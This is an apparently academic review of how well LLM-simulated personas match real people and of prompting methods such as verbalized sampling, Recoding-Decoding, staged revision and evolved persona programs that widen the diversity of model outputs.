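A persona may describe itself accurately without behaving as described. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared 473 adults with seven simulated populations from four models. Each prompt stated a persona's demographics, its personality traits, how much it enjoyed thinking and how reflective it was. A reflective person here is someone who checks a tempting first answer before giving it. One question used to measure reflection is how much dirt is in a hole 3 feet deep, 3 feet wide and 3 feet long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

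The personas' questionnaire answers followed the prompt closely, with the assigned scores accounting for 74% to 96% of the variation in personality and enjoyment of thinking. But the model could produce this result by turning a number in the prompt into matching answers. If the prompt says that somebody loves thinking, agreeing with a statement such as "I enjoy thinking" takes little insight.

The personas were much less realistic on two reasoning tests of four questions each. Fewer than 10% of people got full marks. In the four populations played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, every persona got full marks on both tests, even those described in the prompt as the least reflective. In the other three, played by Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 49% to 85% of personas did.

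Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people. On one test, it gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, the same as the human rate after adjusting for people who had seen the questions before. But only 20% of its personas scored 2 or 3 out of 4, compared with 73% of people. Most of the simulated people got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, whereas real people often fall for one trick but not the next. Scores on the two tests also correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 in the three simulated populations whose scores varied, compared with 0.36 among people.

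Turning off reasoning removed most of the tempting errors from the answers of Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so these two models apparently need reasoning to imitate a person who answers without thinking. Other models rarely made such errors with or without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol made one such error in 2,400 answers across two reasoning settings.

Weatherhead and colleagues also asked people and personas to write about two decisions, including what to do when a video contradicts a doctor's advice about a medicine. They looked for 15 behaviours in the answers, such as consulting a regulator or asking friends. In every simulated population, between 8 and 11 of these behaviours were at least 20 percentage points more common than among people. The personas consulted official sources and made moral appeals much more often than people did. The advice the assistant usually gives may partly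 explain this, but personas given a higher level of reflection also consulted regulators more, so the description had some effect.

People also tend to save effort in ways that models don't. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked people and GPT-4o to edit summaries for different audiences. People's versions for children averaged 88 tokens, while GPT-4o's averaged 157. In one part of the experiment, all the people seemed to have just cut sentences. The study kept only 30 of the 76 people it recruited. Its prompts also described the audience rather than an individual editor, so it mainly shows how a model's default editing differs from people's.

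### Missing information and unused information

A persona prompt can fail because the description lacks the relevant information or because the model doesn't use it properly. An experiment by Park and colleagues helps to separate these causes. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would later predict. With only demographics about each new person, the trained model matched 62.2% of survey answers, barely more than the 59.3% from a single guess. Demographics therefore seem to contain little information about an individual's attitudes, and rewording the prompt can't add any. With interviews and survey answers, the model matched 75.2% after this training but only 69.0% without it, so without the training it had failed to use some of the information in the prompt.

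Demographics can still be useful for predicting groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a model given these figures can predict the difference between the groups exactly. Its best prediction for an individual is the majority view in that person's group, which is right 60% of the time.

The same distinction helps explain a result from Psych-201, the collection of psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues put facts about each participant before the transcript, including age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. These facts barely changed how well the models predicted individual responses ($d$ between −0.02 and 0.02). Base models benefited no more than assistants, and the result was the same in experiments on development, where age is known to matter.

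However, the model could also see everything the participant had done earlier in the session. If someone has already pressed the wrong key several times, knowing her age adds little to a prediction of what she will do next. The result shows that these descriptions add almost nothing to a record of the person's behaviour. They might be more useful at the start of a session, before there is such a record.

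Relevant information seems to matter more than a long or vivid description. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Overall, a list of survey answers was as useful as an interview, but interviews were better for questions about background and work, and survey answers were better for questions about attitudes.

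Summaries can leave out details that a later question depends on. Reducing the interviews to bullet points lowered the accuracy of Park's simulations by less than one percentage point, but *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that for Twin-2K-500 a summary did worse than the full record.

The evidence on invented life stories is less clear. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini had an average error of 18.3 percentage points for groups defined by age and sex when it was given life stories, and 22.3 when it was given demographics instead. Even with the stories, the simulations didn't beat a naive baseline. The study also cites a survey of Seoul on which life stories made the results worse.

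The interviews may not contain the information needed to predict choices in the economic games. Even after training on other people's choices, Qwen3.5-27B had an average error of 0.24 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.25 with demographics. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the trained models gave nearly everyone the same answer. But what people say about their values may not reveal how they act when money is at stake. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) similarly argues that interviews bring out traits rather than the rules people use to make decisions. Park and colleagues suggest adding observations of behaviour, such as records of computer use.

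On the reasoning tests, by contrast, the prompt stated how reflective each persona was, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers did not reflect it. More detail about the person is unlikely to solve this. An alternative is to have the model work out how the person would see the situation before it answers. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in three separate calls. The first call turns the profile into scores for traits such as sensitivity to fairness, and rules such as "cooperates less when betrayal is likely". The second uses these to estimate how the person feels in the experiment, for example how trusting or conflicted. The third receives only this estimate and the task, and makes the decision.

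In all four models tested, this method matched human results on two sets of classic psychology experiments better than demographics, life stories or ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. The researchers compared only group results, such as the share of people who cooperated, so the method may not predict individual behaviour any better.

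## Prompts that move a model away from its typical answer

People looking for ideas need varied answers rather than an accurate simulation of a person. They can try to get this variety by changing how the software picks tokens, what they ask for, or the other text in the model's context.

### Temperature and requests for originality

Raising the temperature adds little variety to a model's answers. Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for 990 ideas for fitness products. At a temperature of 1, the ideas covered 89 combinations of fitness area, need and product form. At 1.5 they covered 97, while 990 ideas from people covered more than 200. At 2, much of the text was too garbled to sort.

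Luo and colleagues tested several simple changes on GPT-3.5. They asked it for five ideas on each of 50 brainstorming topics and repeated each request 50 times. A judge model rated how different pairs of outputs were and whether each output was relevant. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Change to the request | Diversity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.997 |
| Adding "Think outside the box" | 0.67 | 0.995 |
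| Adding one of 50 such phrases, varied between requests | 0.81 | 0.865 |
| Temperature of 1.6, with grammar correction | 0.81 | 0.920 |
| Keeping earlier answers in the conversation | 0.91 | 0.981 |

"Think outside the box" changes every request in the same way, so it may just give the model a new typical answer. Similarly, GPT-4o picked 37 when told not to pick 42. Varying the phrase from request to request helped more, but about one in seven of the resulting outputs was irrelevant. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation worked well because the model could avoid repeating them. However, this can't make different users' first answers differ, since each user starts with an empty conversation.

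Raising the temperature involves a similar trade-off between variety and relevance. When Luo and colleagues raised it from 1.4 to 1.6, the average number of distinct ideas per topic rose from 201 to 236, but relevance fell from 99.2% to 92.0%. At 1.7 and above, the number of distinct ideas also fell, because more of the text was meaningless.

A request for originality can work better if it says what the answer should differ from. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on short stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects, with 150 answers per prompt. Every prompt asked for a novel answer, and some also told the model to stand out from other responses it might generate for the same task. This extra instruction raised the average embedding distance between answers by 0.04 to 0.06.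 It also improved automatic quality scores, but used about 10% more tokens.

Having the model plan first helped much more. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked the model, in a single call, for five broad directions its answers could take. They then asked for 30 answers in each direction, again telling the model to stand out. This raised the average distance by 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the model. So these models could name directions they seldom took without a plan.

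*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma et al., 2026) found that simple prompts like "think outside the box" increased the novelty of ideas more than elaborate creativity methods like SCAMPER, a checklist of ways to alter an existing product. But models from different companies still converged on similar ideas, so a prompt can make each idea less ordinary without making the ideas very different from one another.

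### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and their probabilities. It comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse. A user can follow these steps:

1. Ask for five possible responses to the request, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell the model to sample at random from the full distribution of responses. To get unusual answers, ask for the tails of the distribution instead, with each probability below 0.10.
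3. Use all five responses, or pick one at random. For more, ask for another five or start a new conversation.

To see why this works, imagine a model so collapsed that it always gives its most probable reply. If we ask it 30 times for a joke about coffee, we get the same joke 30 times. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. But if we ask for five jokes, the most probable reply is a list, and lists rarely repeat a joke. Six such requests would give us the same five jokes six times, so we would see five different jokes instead of one, even though the model still always gives its most probable reply.

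Zhang and colleagues argue that asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities does more than asking for the list alone, which treats the answers as equally likely. The probabilities describe how common different answers are, and the model can base them on what it learned in pre-training.

They tested the method on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table shows the average embedding distance between answers as a percentage, averaged over the models tested.

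| | Plain request | Asking for "another" each time | List of five | List with probabilities | Reasoning, then list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 26.0 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 38.2 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 62.9 |

The often-quoted gain of 1.6 to 2.1 times compares prompts that ask for both a list and probabilities with plain requests. Asking for an ordinary list accounts for 59% to 89% of that gain, depending on the task, and the probabilities add the rest. For stories, though, human raters noticed a difference only when the prompt asked for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 for plain requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

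These scores don't show that different users would get different lists. If six requests each returned the same list of five jokes, 83% of the pairs among the 30 jokes would still be different. Users who took the first joke would then all get the same one, which is a good reason to pick at random.

The threshold in the second step gives users some control over how unusual the answers are. When Zhang and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.001 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answers became more diverse. Diversity also increased 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones.

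Verbalized sampling also provides evidence that prompts can still reach much of the diversity that post-training seems to remove. Zhang and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on poems. After preference training, plain requests recovered only 24% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling recovered 67%.

### Whether the stated probabilities are right

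Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, things given a 15% chance happen 15% of the time. A joke's probability could refer to how often the model tells it, how often it appears in the training text or how often people tell it.

The probabilities a model states may not match how often it gives each answer when asked directly. In the coffee example, the model gave a joke about a latte in therapy a probability of 15%, but a plain request produced the mugging joke all five times, and that joke wasn't on the list. The five stated probabilities also add up to only 47%, so drawing a joke according to them requires rescaling, which raises the latte joke's probability to 32%.

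Zhang and colleagues report one encouraging result on matching the training text. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for US states with probabilities, averaged its answers over ten trials, and compared the averages with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, a much closer match than plain requests gave, where 95% of the answers were California. But 0.12 still allows noticeable errors, since describing a 70/30 split as 46/54 would give about the same divergence.

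A list can be unrepresentative even when its probabilities are accurate. In a broader test with 40 questions of this kind, Zhang and colleagues collected 100 answers per question, with 20 in each list. If no list repeats an answer, no answer can make up more than 5% of the total, however common it is in the training text. The lists with probabilities included 67% of the valid answers, compared with 64% for ordinary lists and 10% for plain requests. The frequencies of the listed answers were closer to those in the training text than with plain requests (a divergence of 3.50 compared with 14.43), but still far from a close match.

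Zhang and colleagues also compared the method's results with human behaviour in conversations where one person tries to persuade another to give to a children's charity. A model played the potential donor, based on a description of the real participant. At each turn it wrote several possible replies, and the software picked one. The simulated donations were closer to the real ones than those produced by ordinary prompting. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on such conversations. The simulated donors still used more complex language than people did. The experiment shows that the method can make a simulation's proportions more realistic, but it doesn't test whether the stated probabilities are correct.

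The numbers are therefore best read as rough labels for common and unusual answers. A 10% limit is also a weak definition of the tails when thousands of answers are possible, since most ordinary jokes about coffee would probably fall below it.

### Adding randomness from outside

Verbalized sampling relies on the model to think of different answers. Recoding-Decoding, the method of Luo, King and colleagues, in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, uses random words to push the model in different directions. It works as follows:

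1. Draw a noun at random from 2,000 common English nouns and put it before the prompt, for example as "Related to FOOD".
2. Draw the first three letters of a common word, such as "Pas", and put them where the answer will begin.
3. Have the model complete the sentence.
4. Keep the sentence, discard the noun, and draw a new noun and new letters for the next sentence.
5. When the answer is long enough, have the model correct the grammar.

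When the task is to suggest a topic in world history, "food" and "Pas" might lead to pasta and the Silk Road, while "sky" and "Tib" might lead to Tibetan sky burials. The letters block the model's usual opening, and the noun suggests another subject. The 1,450 possible sets of letters combine with the nouns to give 2.9 million starting points for the first sentence alone, so even a model that always chose the most probable continuation would get a different prompt nearly every time.

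The method works best with an interface that only continues a text. A chat model may treat "Pas" as a typing error, so Luo and colleagues tell it to act as a text-completion program. With this instruction, the method also increases the chat model's diversity, but by less. Using only the noun or only the letters works nearly as well as using both.

Luo and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 for five interesting battlefields in world history and repeated the request 1,000 times. Plain requests produced only 19 different battlefields, all in Europe or America, such as Gettysburg and Waterloo. Recoding-Decoding produced 1,307, including many in Asia and Africa. In a test with 250 design ideas, it produced 244 distinct ones, compared with 35 for plain requests.

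The results across the 50 brainstorming topics were similar. With plain requests, Gemini 3 had a diversity score of 0.47, lower than GPT-3.5's 0.64, but Recoding-Decoding scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on all four models tested.

On GPT-3.5, it also produced 333 distinct ideas per topic, compared with 236 at the best temperature. But 50 requests for five ideas each should have given only 250, so the model must have produced more than requested, which may explain part of the advantage.

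Luo and colleagues also compared their method with verbalized sampling and with people on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench. For each prompt, they took five results and used embeddings to check whether all five fell into different groups.

| Source of the answers | Prompts with five distinct results |
|---|---|
| Recoding-Decoding | 95% |
| Verbalized sampling | 85% |
| People | 82% |
| Plain requests to GPT-5.1 | 15% |

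The small difference between verbalized sampling and people may not mean much, because embeddings also reflect wording. The gap between all three and plain requests is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

Random words can also lead the model into mistakes. Of the 5,000 battlefields that Recoding-Decoding named, including repeats, 113 failed a relevance check, compared with none from plain requests. Luo and colleagues removed these before counting. They leave fact-checking out of the method because it tends to turn unusual answers back into conventional ones, so users have to check the facts separately.

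Researchers can instead add the randomness inside the model, but this requires access to its internal workings, which users of closed models don't have. In *Continuous Context Sampling Allows Extending Diversity Boundaries of Large Language Models*, Bystroński, Han and colleagues (2026) fed random lists of numbers into a small open model, Mistral 7B, as if they were part of the prompt. Among 30 answers, an average of 16.5 were distinct, compared with 13.3 when the model could see its earlier answers.

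### Starting each session somewhere different

A persona can also add variety, whether or not it accurately represents anyone. Deng and colleagues tested this by asking 99 people to each think of ten fitness products, one at a time. They gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions under each of three conditions.

In one condition, the model had no persona. In another, it played a different well-known figure from the fitness industry in each session, such as the founder of Lululemon. In the third, it played an ordinary persona in each session, drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented ones. These included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

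| | Category combinations in all ideas | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.3 | 1.02 |
| No persona | 89 | 8.7 | 1.02 |
| Fitness innovators | 164 | 12.3 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 14.1 | 0.88 |

Without personas, the model's sessions started with similar ideas. Each session then explored about as widely as a person did, so the model differed from people mainly in its starting ideas. Ordinary personas almost removed this difference. But a persona stays in the prompt and influences every idea, which increased fixation within each session.

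Ordinary personas also beat the fitness innovators, as Deng and colleagues had predicted, but this may be because the ordinary personas were more varied. They came from many walks of life, while nearly all the innovators came from the fitness industry. A fairer test of the effect of fame would compare famous people from many fields with ordinary people from the same fields.

### Revising ideas before developing them

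To reduce fixation, Deng and colleagues adapted a staged prompt from earlier research. They call it chain-of-thought prompting, but the stages are specific to finding ideas:

1. Ask for ten ideas as short titles only.
2. Ask the model to make them bolder and more different, so that no two are the same.
3. Ask it to develop each title into a full idea.

A long first idea can influence all the ideas that follow it. Short titles give the model less text to imitate, and the model revises the titles before adding details.

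The second experiment compared people and GPT-4o with and without this procedure. Only 83 people in the new human group met the study's conditions, so Deng and colleagues used 83 sessions from each group.

| Category combinations | One idea at a time | Staged revision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| No persona | 85 | 152 |
| Ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

With ordinary personas and staged revision, the model covered 22% more combinations than people working normally. The procedure didn't help people, perhaps because they find it hard to abandon an idea once they have thought of it.

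Staged revision also had the model write its ten initial ideas all at once instead of one at a time. When Deng and colleagues applied revision to finished lists of ideas that the model had written one by one, the number of combinations rose from 190 to 203 with ordinary personas and from 85 to 103 without personas. These gains were only about a quarter of the original ones. The method therefore works better when the model is asked for short titles from the start than when it is asked to revise a finished list.

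Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model. This table uses all 99 sessions in each condition.

| | Combinations, GPT-4o | Combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol | Categories in ten first ideas, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 68 | 4.2 |
| Staged revision | 162 | 144 | 8.3 |
| Fitness innovators | 164 | 172 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 13.1 |
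| Ordinary personas with staged revision | 264 | 263 | 15.1 |

Every idea has three categories, so ten identical first ideas would cover three. Without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol covered only 4.2 categories, so its separate sessions began with almost the same kind of product. GPT-4o covered 8.7, and people covered 14.3. But the prompts still worked on the newer model, and the combined method again covered more combinations than people, who covered 208.

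The advantage of ordinary personas shrank. On GPT-5.6 Sol, their first ideas were no more diverse than the fitness innovators', within statistical error. Deng and colleagues suggest that newer models may follow all kinds of personas more closely.

Staged revision doesn't always make separate sessions start with different ideas. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, revision alone reduced the number of categories among the first ideas of ten sessions from 9.1 to 7.1, even though it made each session more varied. Adding personas raised the number to 15.0. A company that wants ideas that differ from its competitors' therefore needs a different starting point as well as a better procedure.

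### Cost, quality and duration

The methods differ in how much extra text the model has to write or read.

| Method | Approximate extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | None | Garbled text, and no longer available on some leading models |
| Instruction to stand out | 10% more tokens | Small gain |
| Planning five directions | 60% more tokens on GPT-5.4 | Someone has to manage many separate requests |
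| Verbalized sampling | Little if the user wants all five answers, about five times if only one | Separate users may get similar lists |
| Recoding-Decoding | Grammar correction doubles the tokens | A separate call for each sentence, and facts need checking |
| Ordinary personas with staged revision | A short description and a set of titles per session | Needs a collection of varied personas |

Methods that show the model earlier answers and ask for something different can use more tokens than they seem to, because generating the earlier answers also takes tokens. Ibrahim and colleagues found that showing GPT-5.4 three earlier answers in each call gave almost the same diversity as planning five directions. But it used 3.7 times as many tokens as plain requests, compared with 1.6 times for planning.

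The quality of the ideas is harder to compare. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the basic version of verbalized sampling slightly lowered the scores from a judge model, particularly for smaller models. Having larger models reason first or produce their lists over several turns avoided this loss and could raise quality. Luo and colleagues measured only relevance, because automatic quality scores penalise unusual ideas. Deng and colleagues counted categories and left open whether the more varied products would be more useful. None of these studies shows which method would give a company the most good ideas for its money.

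We know more about how long the effect lasts for Recoding-Decoding than for the other methods. After 1,000 runs, it was still producing new ideas at a nearly constant rate on some topics, such as advertising campaigns, but it slowed down on topics with fewer possibilities, such as fashion accessories. Luo and colleagues compared it with verbalized sampling over only five results per prompt, so that comparison doesn't show which would do better over 1,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that quality falls if a single list is too long. Personas can provide new starting points until they run out, but even with staged revision, GPT-4o's sessions added new categories at only about a third of the maximum possible rate.

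Verbalized sampling or short titles with revision should usually be enough for a handful of ideas, and neither needs special software. For hundreds of ideas, it makes sense to vary the starting point automatically, with random words or personas.

### More varied than people

A method can produce more variety than people do and still misrepresent them. If we asked five of the American students to name a tree, about half the time at least two would say "oak", so a perfect simulation of them would often give fewer than five distinct answers. Recoding-Decoding's score of 95%, against 82% for people, therefore doesn't make it more human-like.

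The product experiments have the same limitation. People and ordinary personas both covered 208 combinations, but these may not have been the same 208, or equally common in the two groups. If 100 people suggested dumbbells and only one persona did, both groups would get the same credit for that combination. The 99 personas also weren't a representative sample of the public. They included a quantum physicist, a palaeontologist, a cryptographer and several computer scientists.

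Random words can bring the proportions closer to a target if the user already knows the target. Luo and colleagues asked for facts about 18th-century world history and inserted the word "China" at the start of a chosen share of sentences. As they raised that share from 5% to 80%, the amount of Chinese history rose in proportion. Asking the model for "a minimal focus on China" gave less control, and produced more Chinese history than inserting the word in 15% of sentences. A researcher could use the same technique to make 2% of the council's simulated residents talk about the ferry, but would need to survey the real residents to know that 2% is the right figure.

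## Generating rare kinds of people on purpose

Random personas can widen a model's range of ideas, but they include rare people only by chance. The alternative is to decide which behaviours the simulated people should show and then search for descriptions that produce them.

Quality-diversity search looks for the best solution of each kind, rather than a single best solution as most search methods do. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) proposed its best-known version, MAP-Elites. The user divides the behaviour space into cells, for example a 5 × 5 grid of sociability and thrift, and the program keeps at most one example per cell. As *DEI* (2026) briefly describes, the program repeatedly picks a stored example, changes it a little, tests the result and sees which cell it falls in. If that cell is empty or holds a worse example, the program stores the new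 one there. A prompt that produces a shy person with ordinary spending habits may need only a few such changes to produce a recluse who gives all his money away, even if the model would almost never have invented him from scratch.

*Diverse Prompts* (2025) compares MAP-Elites with random search as ways to find prompts for tasks such as logic puzzles. Good prompts filled more than 60% of the space in 21 of 28 runs with MAP-Elites, but in only six with random search. On one logic task, however, good prompts filled only 20% of the space, because only prompts without worked examples did well. An empty part of the space may therefore mean that the search failed or that no good prompt exists there. In a search for simulated people, it may mean that no such person exists.

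### From positions to people

Paglieri and colleagues search for a program rather than a prompt. Given a setting, some axes of difference and a number of people, the program writes that many personas. They test each candidate program as follows:

1. From a short description of a setting, such as elderly villagers in rural Japan, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes two or three axes of difference and writes a questionnaire with several statements per axis.
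2. The candidate program decides where each person falls on the axes, and a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, writes a short description to fit.
3. Gemma expands each description into a full persona.
4. Gemma plays each persona and fills in the questionnaire. Before each answer, it considers what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is playing and what such a person would do. The software then clears the persona's memory, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.
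5. The average answer on each axis turns each persona into a point, and six measures score how well the points fill the space.

The second step largely determines how varied the population is. Ordinary random positions leave gaps and clumps, so one of the starting programs used quasi-random positions, which avoid both. The Halton sequence is a simple way to produce these. It splits one axis into halves, quarters and eighths, and the other into thirds and ninths.

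Suppose the setting is the council's bridge, and the axes are trust in the council and attachment to the ferry, each running from 0 to 1. The first eight Halton positions put two people in each quarter of the square. Eight ordinary random positions would leave at least one quarter empty about 38% of the time. Here is one invented person from each quarter.

| Trust in the council | Attachment to the ferry | Short description |
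|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.11 | A treasurer who reads every council report and gets seasick |
| 0.63 | 0.78 | A retired ferry captain who expects the council to look after the crew |
| 0.38 | 0.22 | A plumber who wants a bridge but expects the council to overspend |
| 0.06 | 0.89 | A fishmonger who thinks the council has already decided and will fight for the ferry |

The full persona for the fishmonger might begin: "When the council announces a plan, I look for who gains from it." She should then average about 1.2 on trust, on a scale from 1 to 5. If she averages 3, the description hasn't worked, and her point falls halfway along the trust axis instead of near its low end. The measures use the personas' actual positions rather than their target positions, so they can detect persona collapse.

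Coverage is the share of randomly chosen points in the space that have a persona nearby. "Nearby" means within a distance at which an evenly spread population of the same size would cover at least 99% of the space. The other measures are the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the personas, the average distance between personas, the distance between the closest two, the size of the largest empty region and the KL divergence from an evenly spread population. Paglieri and colleagues use several measures because a program can score well on any one of them without spreading the personas well. For example, putting all the personas in the corners gives the largest volume but leaves the middle empty.

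### Evolving the program

AlphaEvolve, a Google system, improved the program over 500 rounds. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote part of the code, and the new version generated 25 people for each questionnaire in a training batch. Ten groups of programs evolved separately, and each group kept its best program on each of the six measures. About every 100 rounds, copies of programs from the best groups replaced those in the weakest groups. Unlike MAP-Elites on personas, which stores one person per cell, this search stores programs that are good at different measures.

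The evolutionary run took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little compute to use. On ten new questionnaires, with subjects from Cold War anxiety to the values of Mongolian nomads, the program covered 82% of the space, compared with 44% for personas with only a name. It also worked with two other models in place of Gemma. These results come from a single run, so another might do better or worse.

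Most of the best programs shared four changes from the starting versions:

- They described personas in the first person.
- They used quasi-random positions.
- They replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions.
- They gave examples of how the person behaves in particular situations.

One such persona, a former electrician who lost his work to automation, says, "my first instinct isn't to ask what's possible, but what's being lost". But the program with the best average coverage wrote in the third person, so the first person isn't essential. The search also didn't invent all of these changes. A starting program already used quasi-random positions, and the researchers' standing suggestions to Gemini included replacing memories with beliefs and adding sample reactions.

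The search improved only what it measured, so other details could stay typical. The electrician, for example, is called Elias, a name that appears in a quarter of the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected.

### Comparison with people

Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each of five sources with 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire. They also had groups of 25 personas react to each of two imaginary products, a food-delivery app that charged $140 a week for a fixed meal plan and an assistant that planned a move to London. A model then extracted the problems the personas raised.

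| Source of the personas | Inside the human range | Human range covered | KL divergence from people | Problems found, food app | Problems found, move to London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98% | 62.9% | 0.99 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| US demographics (Nemotron) | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Invented formative memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 | 61.7% | 68.9% |
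| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 | 15.7% | 46.9% |

Held-out real people covered 91.1%, because some of the 1,000 others weren't close to anyone in a group of 100. The evolved program therefore reached about two-thirds of a realistic maximum.

The comparison with Nemotron favours the evolved program. The evolved program takes the axes as an input, so it can set each person's traits directly, whereas Nemotron is a fixed collection of personas that can't be adapted to the questionnaire. The human answers also came from online personality tests, whose takers are a different population from the one the demographic personas were meant to represent. Claude's program is a better comparison because it was written from the same starting code and for the same goal. When Paglieri and colleagues resampled the data, the evolved program's lead over Claude's averaged 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval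 from 1.4 to 13.0.

In the product tests, personas planning a move noticed that visa dates clashed with school enrolment and that deposits were due before the first salary. But the percentages are shares of the problems that all five groups of personas found combined, so they leave out any problem that real customers would notice but no persona did. On the food app, the gap between the evolved program and Claude's was within the margin of error.

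### Whether covering the tails improves the proportions

Paglieri and colleagues argue that matching human distributions requires overcoming mode collapse first. Their results support this for populations that start out too narrow. The evolved program had both the widest coverage and the lowest KL divergence, and when they checked each trait separately, it was also closer to people on four of the five.

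But widening a population helps only up to a point. Suppose people's scores on a trait follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and simulated scores follow one with the same average and a standard deviation of $s$. The KL divergence is then

$$\ln s + \frac{1}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

| Spread of the simulated scores | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from people | 0.81 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

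Going from 0.5 to 0.8 removes most of the error, but going from 1 to 2 creates a new one. Nothing in the evolutionary search stops it at the human spread, because its measures reward an even spread over the whole space, and real people aren't evenly spread. In the council example, the simulation with a third of residents against the bridge covers every view but gets 36% of the answers wrong. So the better match to people came from how narrow the other populations were, and covering more of the space could make the match worse.

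### Reweighting a covered population

Paglieri and colleagues claim that a population with full coverage can match any target. This relies on weighting each simulated person by the real share of that kind of person divided by the simulated share. In the simulated town with 34 people for a tax, 33 for a toll and 33 against the bridge, the weights are 2.06, 0.85 and 0.06, which change the totals to 70, 28 and 2.

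Uneven weights make the sample less informative. The number of equally weighted people who would be as informative is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

For this town it is about 60 out of 100. If the simulation had five people for a tax, 47 for a toll and 48 against the bridge, each of the five would count 14 times, and the sample would be worth about ten people. A population made up mostly of unusual people therefore gives a poor estimate of what ordinary people think.

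Matching any target also requires full coverage, which the evolved program didn't reach. If no survey provides the target, researchers could ask the model for the whole distribution of answers and then assign the answers to characters, as *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) proposes. It finds that asking for the distribution works better than running a separate agent for each of 2,414 real survey respondents, but that distribution is still only the model's estimate.

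A larger problem is that weights that correct the answers to one question can leave the answers to others wrong. If every simulated supporter of the ferry distrusts the council, but only half of the real ones do, giving the simulated supporters less weight doesn't change the share of them who distrust it. The researcher could weight on both questions if the simulation included ferry supporters who trust the council. But ten questions with three options each have 59,049 combinations of answers, far more than any practical number of personas could cover.

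In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025; a different Hu from the one behind SimBench) tested whether selecting personas to match a population on one questionnaire also reduces error on others. They wrote about 160,000 personas from people's blogs and posts, had models answer a personality questionnaire as each persona, and selected 5,000 whose answers together resembled those of a million people. The selected set had 29% less error than a random set of 5,000 on that questionnaire, but only 5% less on three others. The raw personas already did better than existing collections, so starting from real people's writing seems to have helped more on new questions than the selection did.

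*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) compares real and simulated people on 100 survey answers together, rather than one question at a time. It measures the distance from each real person to the nearest simulated one. Its score, the respondent coverage gap, is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same percentile for distances between real people. Another sample of real people would score about 1.

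On the American National Election Studies, GPT-5.4 nano scored 1.37, where lower is better. Correcting its proportions on every question lowered the score to 1.23, barely better than the 1.25 of a program that draws each answer independently in the right proportions. A simple statistical model that also matched the links between pairs of questions scored 1.09, although it had the advantage of being fitted to the same people. So simulated people can match the real proportions on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't.

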